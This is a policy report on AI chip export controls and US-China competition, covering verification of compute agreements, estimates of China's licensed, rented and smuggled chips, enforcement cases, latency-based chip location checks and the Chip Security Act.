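Finding out what the chips are doing is more difficult. One method is to account for their time. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million H100-hours at full speed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for roughly 97 per cent of them before inspectors could rule out a secret run of that size. An operator could also divide the run among several sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

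Inspectors could check an operator's records in several ways:

- **Repeating the work.** They could run a sample of the declared work again and compare the results. This requires a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets.
- **Limiting connections.** The operator could link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.
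- **Adding a secure processor.** A second processor next to the AI chip could record what is in its memory or control which other chips it works with. A sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would be useful for an agreement with China, which may already have hundreds of thousands of H200s.

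To test a model, the two sides could run it in a protected area of the processor that accepts only code both have approved. But existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government, and evaluators still don't know how to test for many dangerous abilities.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they let inspectors in. Most of the technical methods that would make inspections less intrusive still needed years of research. They also concede that if export controls and strong protection of model weights kept America ahead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while, without an international agreement.

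### China's official position

The Chinese government says it wants common rules for AI, but it opposes American chip controls. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The day before, on 14 September, Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the government's list of risks and recommends countermeasures. The UN probably suits Beijing because many developing countries there share its objections to American control of technology. President Xi Jinping has promised to help them develop their own AI, and in April 2025 he said that AI could become "an international public good" (translated in Bishop, 2025, *Anger over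 Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*).

China has made less progress on testing. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models. Belfield's agency would need a Chinese partner that could do this testing.

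Beijing reacted sharply to Amodei's September essay on slowing down. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. That week the Commerce Ministry rejected American accusations about distillation and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

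Amodei had also written that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Asked about the American calls for a slowdown, Guo said governments should strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, but he didn't say whether Chinese companies should slow down. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the control America proposes as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. The account doesn't speak officially for the government, but its complaint would apply to any agreement in which the United States and its allies decide who gets chips.

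China's Foreign Ministry called the November 2026 rule on rented computing power "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that America was applying its law to other countries' trade (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In May 2025 it had gone further over the American guidance on Huawei's chips, warning that anyone who helped carry out the guidance might break Chinese law. A company outside China could then face penalties from one government for obeying the other.

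Two days after the ministries' statements, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Trump opposed global AI rules at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), while China wants them to come through the UN.

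The remaining option is talks between the United States and China, which agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks. Bessent expected the November round to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

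## Does less computing power mean weaker AI?

Belfield's agreement and Amodei's coalition both use access to chips as an incentive, which works only if a country with fewer chips builds weaker AI. The main test is China, which has far less compute than America by every estimate, yet 80,000 Hours puts its best models only about six and a half months behind.

### What compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as training compute rises. The loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent and twice the compute cuts it by about 3 per cent. Small cuts in loss have brought large gains in what models can do, so companies pay for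 them. But the curve also means that a laboratory with half its rival's compute is at little disadvantage, and the shortage has to be several times larger before it matters much.

This relationship describes the training of a single model. AI labs also need chips for experiments beforehand and for serving users afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

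The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the difference. An American laboratory has 1,000 units of compute for the year, a Chinese one has 100, and a competitive training run takes 60.

| Use (illustrative figures) | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 60 | 60 | 1 to 1 |
| Experiments | 440 | 20 | 22 to 1 |
| Serving users | 500 | 20 | 25 to 1 |

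The Chinese laboratory can release a model as good as the American one, but it can try far fewer new ideas, so it depends more on other people's, and it can answer only a small fraction as many questions. If training a competitive model takes 180 units of computing power the following year, the American laboratory will still have enough, but the Chinese one won't, even if it stops all other work, unless it has nearly doubled its chips. The two laboratories' finished models could therefore perform equally well while the shortage is already harming the Chinese laboratory in other ways.

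RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but argued that America's real advantage was the number of AI "workers" it could run at once.

### How much less compute China has

No government or company publishes China's total AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented abroad. It converted each type into H100s by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. For smuggled and rented chips, it ran a simulation that drew 200,000 times from ranges of plausible values. The total was equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a third of that total came from Chinese-made chips, and just over a third from chips in foreign data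 centres.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article in the same newsletter, Corvino worked separately from the compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

Corvino found that training used the most computing power and casual chatbot use very little, although he estimated that 175 to 240 million people in China use AI regularly. A shortage of chips for serving users is therefore more likely to show in long tasks, such as writing software, than in ordinary chat.

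If the world has about 20 million H100s, as Epoch AI estimates, China has about a seventh of the world's compute. The rest of the world would then have about six times as much as China, or three to ten times across ChinaTalk's range. Counting in H100s understates China's capacity to serve users. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s, though ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for answering questions.

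Other estimates count different things:

- CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* forecast 14.3 million AI chips in America and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. This counts a slow chip the same as a fast one, so the gap in computing power is larger.
- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by a group that forecasts AI development, gave America about 75 per cent of the advanced chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent.
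- The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much compute each country would gain in 2026. With no American exports to China and no smuggling, America would gain 31 times as much. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip designed for China, the advantage would fall below 4 to 1.

The Institute for Progress estimated America's advantage in chips produced in 2026 at between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

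| Source | What it measures | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Share of advanced chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | All compute China can use, including rented chips | About 6 to 1 for the rest of the world combined |
| Anthropic | Compute if America tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 in one estimate, 21 to 49 in another |

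Anthropic attributes its figure of 11 to "one study" and doesn't describe the method. The figure is a forecast that depends on tighter restrictions, so it doesn't describe today's gap. The 16 to 1 ratio from 80,000 Hours falls between the estimates for all existing chips and those for new ones.

The ratios for new chips are the best guide to where the gap is heading, but they also depend most on policy. The H200s and comparable AMD chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would add about a third to ChinaTalk's total for China if they all shipped.

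### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's performance. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index that combines many tests, with a range of four to fourteen months. Brookings puts the lag at "several months or more" across tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks.

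Percentages can make the gap look smaller. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from 8 to 1.7 per cent on some tests. People often use this to measure China's progress because most leading Chinese models were open-weight. But that figure doesn't show how long the gap would take to close, or whether it would be larger on harder tasks.

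The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran three DeepSeek models and several American ones on 19 tests in September 2025. The best American model led on almost all of them, but its lead varied by type of task. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, the abilities that matter most to the argument about national power. In those areas, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

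Published comparisons can also miss models that laboratories haven't released to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a ranking of publicly available models would have left it out.

A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in compute. According to CNAS, better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months. At that rate, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to less than a twofold difference in compute, while a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute for a training run would have to wait about 27 months for better methods to close the gap. Chinese models are much less than 27 months behind, so either the leading Chinese laboratories use more than a tenth as much compute for their training runs as American ones do, or they are getting help from something besides their own compute and general progress in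 methods.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published V3 in December 2024. Its technical report stated that the final training run had used 2,048 H800 chips for a little under two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, followed in January. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors feared that good AI might no longer need so many chips.

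The technical report had stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. That figure corresponds to only the first of the three rows in the illustrative table. Amodei wrote that month that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost roughly fitted the usual fall in training costs. He also cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which would be about 24 times as many as it used for the V3 training run.

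The case also provides little evidence about how well developers can do without American chips. Jin and colleagues note that both V3 and R1 relied on Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek showed how much a good team could do with chips that the first controls had barely weakened.

According to CSIS, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the chip bans and said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to the H800's limitations, but Liang's estimate seems to come from a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in which he blamed weaker model design and less efficient use of data. If so, it shows that Chinese methods were behind at the time and needed more chips to compensate, which is almost the opposite of the lesson many people drew from DeepSeek's V3 model a few months later.

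Anthropic cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on advanced American chips banned from sale to China. But the Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the company is training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. A strong model trained that way would be much better evidence against the importance of American chips than V3 was.

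### Why the gap is so small

The explanation most favourable to China's laboratories is that they use efficient methods. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research moved towards techniques that save compute, such as compressing models and adapting them efficiently. They also counted forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of open-source language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The timing fits the idea that a shortage of compute encouraged efficiency, but doesn't prove it, since Chinese interest in open models was growing quickly anyway.

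Efficient methods also spread. When DeepSeek publishes a technique, American laboratories can use it on many more chips. The same index that Jin and colleagues cite found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years, and companies in both countries contributed to this. CAISI found one American model that matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average. Efficient methods explain how Chinese laboratories can compete at all, but they don't easily explain why laboratories with more chips aren't further ahead.

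Earlier purchases explain part of it. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. Chips remain useful for years, so a ban reduces China's total compute only slowly. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's compute.

Chinese laboratories seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but training requires fast connections between the chips in one data centre, and the engineers can be on another continent. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia.

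It is harder to judge how much distillation helps Chinese models. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, calls Chinese dependence on it one of Anthropic's "unfounded assumptions". But he mainly questions whether Anthropic, which settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, is the right company to complain, and he doesn't estimate how much Chinese models gain from distillation. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, says that the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's design.

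The controls may also not have had their full effect yet. RAND notes that training went from using two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. When a training run needed a few thousand chips, a Chinese company could get them despite the controls. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with more electricity and harder engineering. By this reasoning, the controls matter more as competitive training runs get larger.

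Some of the shortage would exist even without export controls. Brookings says that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. CSIS witness Gregory Allen thinks China would have raised the money if it could have bought the chips, and might then have built the first million-chip cluster. This is plausible, since China has spent heavily on chip factories, but it can't be checked.

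### Chinese developers after the November rule

The November 2026 rule on rented compute gives the best evidence so far because it took away computing power that Chinese laboratories were using. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, describes the effect on two of them.

Moonshot rents its training compute, mostly abroad. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, because data centres in China couldn't make up the difference. One source thought Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027. The company has looked for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

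Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. The release was delayed, partly because of American safeguards against distillation, according to a source. The new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says it performs as well as models three or four times the size. If that is true, better design is making up for some of the missing compute.

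Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told the news agency AFP that the restrictions on chips and distillation together were a "total lockdown" in the short term, in a report carried by The Korea Times. His online post, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese laboratories would have to rely more on domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own. Jia Zijian, who founded an education company, saw little effect on businesses that build products with AI, because few of them train models.

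These accounts may be exaggerated, because companies that want Beijing's help have a reason to describe the shortage as severe, and the delays are expected rather than confirmed. But the complaints fit the companies' circumstances. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers, which combine Nvidia and Chinese chips. Moonshot also expects the longest delays.

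### Which predictions held

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that China would fall behind if it couldn't get millions of chips. His figures put China's best model seven to ten months behind at the time, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the gap is now slightly shorter. The two estimates use different methods, but they give no sign that the lead has grown. Anthropic replies that China kept getting chips and copying models. The count of smuggled and rented chips supports this, but the reply also makes the theory compatible with either a growing or a shrinking gap. The theory can be tested only now that Washington has tried to close those routes.

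The opposing forecasts did no better. RAND expected China to draw level in 2025, but it didn't on Epoch AI's index. ITIF (2025), Castro's think tank, claimed that controls had accelerated China's efforts to close the gap, but the lag has stayed near seven months for three years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Patel in April that China already had enough compute for a model like Mythos Preview, although Moonshot's warnings about losing its rented chips suggest that at least one leading laboratory has little to spare. However, Abiri's claim that leads in AI last only months has held so far.

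Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term, and told VOA that the real benchmark will be models "fully trained on domestic AI chips". He also suggests that the effects of the two restrictions can be told apart by which releases slow down. Blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between major models, which depend on fine-tuning a finished model, while a lack of compute slows the large training runs behind new flagships. The distinction is less clear for GLM-5.5, a flagship that both restrictions seem to have delayed. The clearest evidence that less computing power means weaker AI would be laboratories that rely on foreign data centres falling further behind than those that already train on Chinese chips.

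## How many restricted chips China still gets

Chinese companies can get restricted American chips by buying them under licence, renting them in other countries or using smugglers. Renting probably supplied the most computing power until November 2026, and smuggling is the hardest to measure. An H200 counts as about one H100 equivalent and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5.

### Licensed sales

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs to China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. BIS approved 879,868 of them. An MI325X counts as about 1.3 H100s, so the approved chips are equivalent to between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100s, depending on how many are AMD's.

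The licences reportedly cap each customer at 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). The committee's data suggest that the cap applies to each seller separately. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and a similar number of AMD chips for one of its subsidiaries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the same arrangement. Didi, a ride-hailing company, got approval for almost 100,000 chips from the two sellers combined.

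Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 of the approvals. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s by May, but none had received any. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing's limits on purchases are probably part of the reason.

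Most of China's legally bought American chips are older purchases. ChinaTalk estimates them at about 460,000 H100 equivalents since 2020, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that comes from the H20, and most of the rest from the A100, A800 and H800. BIS restricted each of these chips only after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them.

### Rented computing power abroad

Before November 2026, the export rules covered where a chip went and who bought it. If ByteDance rented a server in Malaysia from a non-Chinese company, the chips stayed in Malaysia and their owner was a permitted buyer, so the seller needed no licence. Nvidia said the rules deliberately let cloud companies set up and run data centres in countries without such controls, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The November rule on remote access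 now covers some of these arrangements.

The largest deal reported in the press was for about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, which has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, was to own the chips and lease them to ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the cost at around $2.5 billion and the value of Aolani's hardware at the time at about $100 million. It isn't clear who was paying for the expansion. The cluster would have about 100 times the computing power allowed under the November limit for Chinese companies.

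Chinese companies also rent chips outside Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In Norway, ByteDance used more than 2,000 B200s belonging to the British company Nscale. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance signed the contract and provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing didn't directly mention ByteDance (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026). Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese companies, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

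| Customer | Location | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | 7,000 B200s (under consideration) | 17,500 |
| Tencent | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| ByteDance | Norway | 2,000 B200s | 5,000 |

These deals come to about 165,000 H100 equivalents, if a GB300 counts the same as a B200 and all the deals go ahead. ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented computing power is about six times higher, at 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It includes other large projects in Southeast Asia, above all a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and an allowance for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

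King tried to set outer limits on how many chips Chinese companies rent. She started with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted the chips in China, those owned by companies that don't rent out computing power, and those used by American AI laboratories. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory rent. Press reports supported only about 670,000, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

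Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The November rule therefore affects agreements that still have years to run. ChinaTalk's estimate predates the rule and may soon be too high.

### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Like ChinaTalk's, the estimate came from a simulation, in this case of the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders. The paper also reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

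ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100 equivalents for both years together. The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total through 2025 at 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- **Chips that went missing on the way.** Epoch AI added up the public allegations and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusted for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
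- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one probably sells in a year. It then added an allowance for chips that don't go through dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light. If journalists and investigators had found 80 per cent of it, the 282,000 alleged would mean a total of about 350,000, before any discount for false allegations. If they had found only 10 per cent, the total would be 2.8 million. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

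The three estimates are fairly close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI based its dealer method on CNAS's, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large.

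Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell technology in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. It has never been legal to sell Blackwell chips to China.

### Adding up the three channels

| Channel | H100 equivalents | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
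| Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled through 2025 (alternative) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| **Total** | **1.9 to 2.2 million** | **1.2 to 4 million** | Sum |

Chinese companies therefore had access to about 2 million H100 equivalents of foreign computing power, about a tenth of the world's total. About half of it was in other countries. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the three ranges overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because the estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. But King's upper limit for rented chips is far above the range, so the total could be much higher. The total excludes the approved H200s and MI325Xs.

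Epoch AI's customs data suggest that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips that China made itself. This gives some support to ChinaTalk's figures for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which total about 9 per cent. Customs data can't be used to check the figure for rented chips, which is the largest and least certain.

### How the United States enforces the rules

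Selling restricted American chips isn't illegal in China, so enforcement has to stop them before they get there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on sellers to check their customers, investigators to follow up suspicious orders and prosecutors to punish violations. The Center for a New American Security put the agency's 2025 budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls, and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House had asked for $313 million for BIS for the following year.

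CNAS found that smuggling American technology into China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. It estimated that several 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. It recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, as the American financial regulator does.

Enforcement has since become more aggressive. The largest case is the Supermicro prosecution of March 2026, over about $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that the defendants sent the servers to a company that couldn't have used so many, and that most went on to China through brokers. But it alleges specific arrivals in China for only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived. The case accounts for about half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and prosecutors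 have yet to prove it in court.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, accounts for most of the other half. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its founding in 2023, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone there.

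The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later (Raj, *Explained*). BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Treasury Secretary Bessent said his department had wanted the listing for months (NextShark, *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department has not charged it.

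BIS also listed six companies in Southeast Asia, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting restricted chips (Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). McGuire argued that Megaspeed's listing would have little effect, because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and BIS had not applied the special direct product rule that it usually adds for such companies. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because another version of the rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. This seems right for Nvidia's best chips, but McGuire's point may still apply to less powerful ones.

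Other governments have acted too. In 2025, Singapore charged three men in a fraud case involving servers worth $390 million, and in July of that year Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced American chips. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Sellers and regulators mostly lose track of chips once they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the American controls rely on someone being able to check who is using a chip and where, but provide no way to do so. Location verification is meant to fill that gap.

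CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by researchers at a Georgetown University think tank, recommends a method based on "pings". A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which answers using a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

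distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore sends the chip a signal and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and no signal can go faster, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China.

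A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore through fibre, so a faster reply shows that the chip is not there. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere up to 3,000 kilometres away, which includes both Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, because congestion or an indirect cable route could have delayed the signal. Confirming that a chip has gone missing takes an inspection.

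Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server also works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the reply came back in less than 1.4 milliseconds. The method would need many servers close to the chips.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied it to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could respond in place of a chip in China. A chip with no internet connection can't respond at all, which may be suspicious, but some owners legitimately keep their data centres offline for security.

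CSET concludes that location verification is affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also thinks policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It recommends having an independent organisation run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and following up the leads with physical inspections.

Location verification addresses only smuggling. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia would pass the check, because it is where its owner says it is.

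### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would make some form of this checking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism that shows whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

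The bill doesn't require pings, so the department could choose regular inspections or inventories instead. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips beforehand or bring them back for the visit. The objection is sound, although the department could still order surprise inspections.

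The bill had changed little by the time lawmakers agreed to put it in the annual defence act, according to Eastland, but it was not yet law on 4 December 2026.

Nvidia opposed the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software for customers that could indicate which country a chip was in. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

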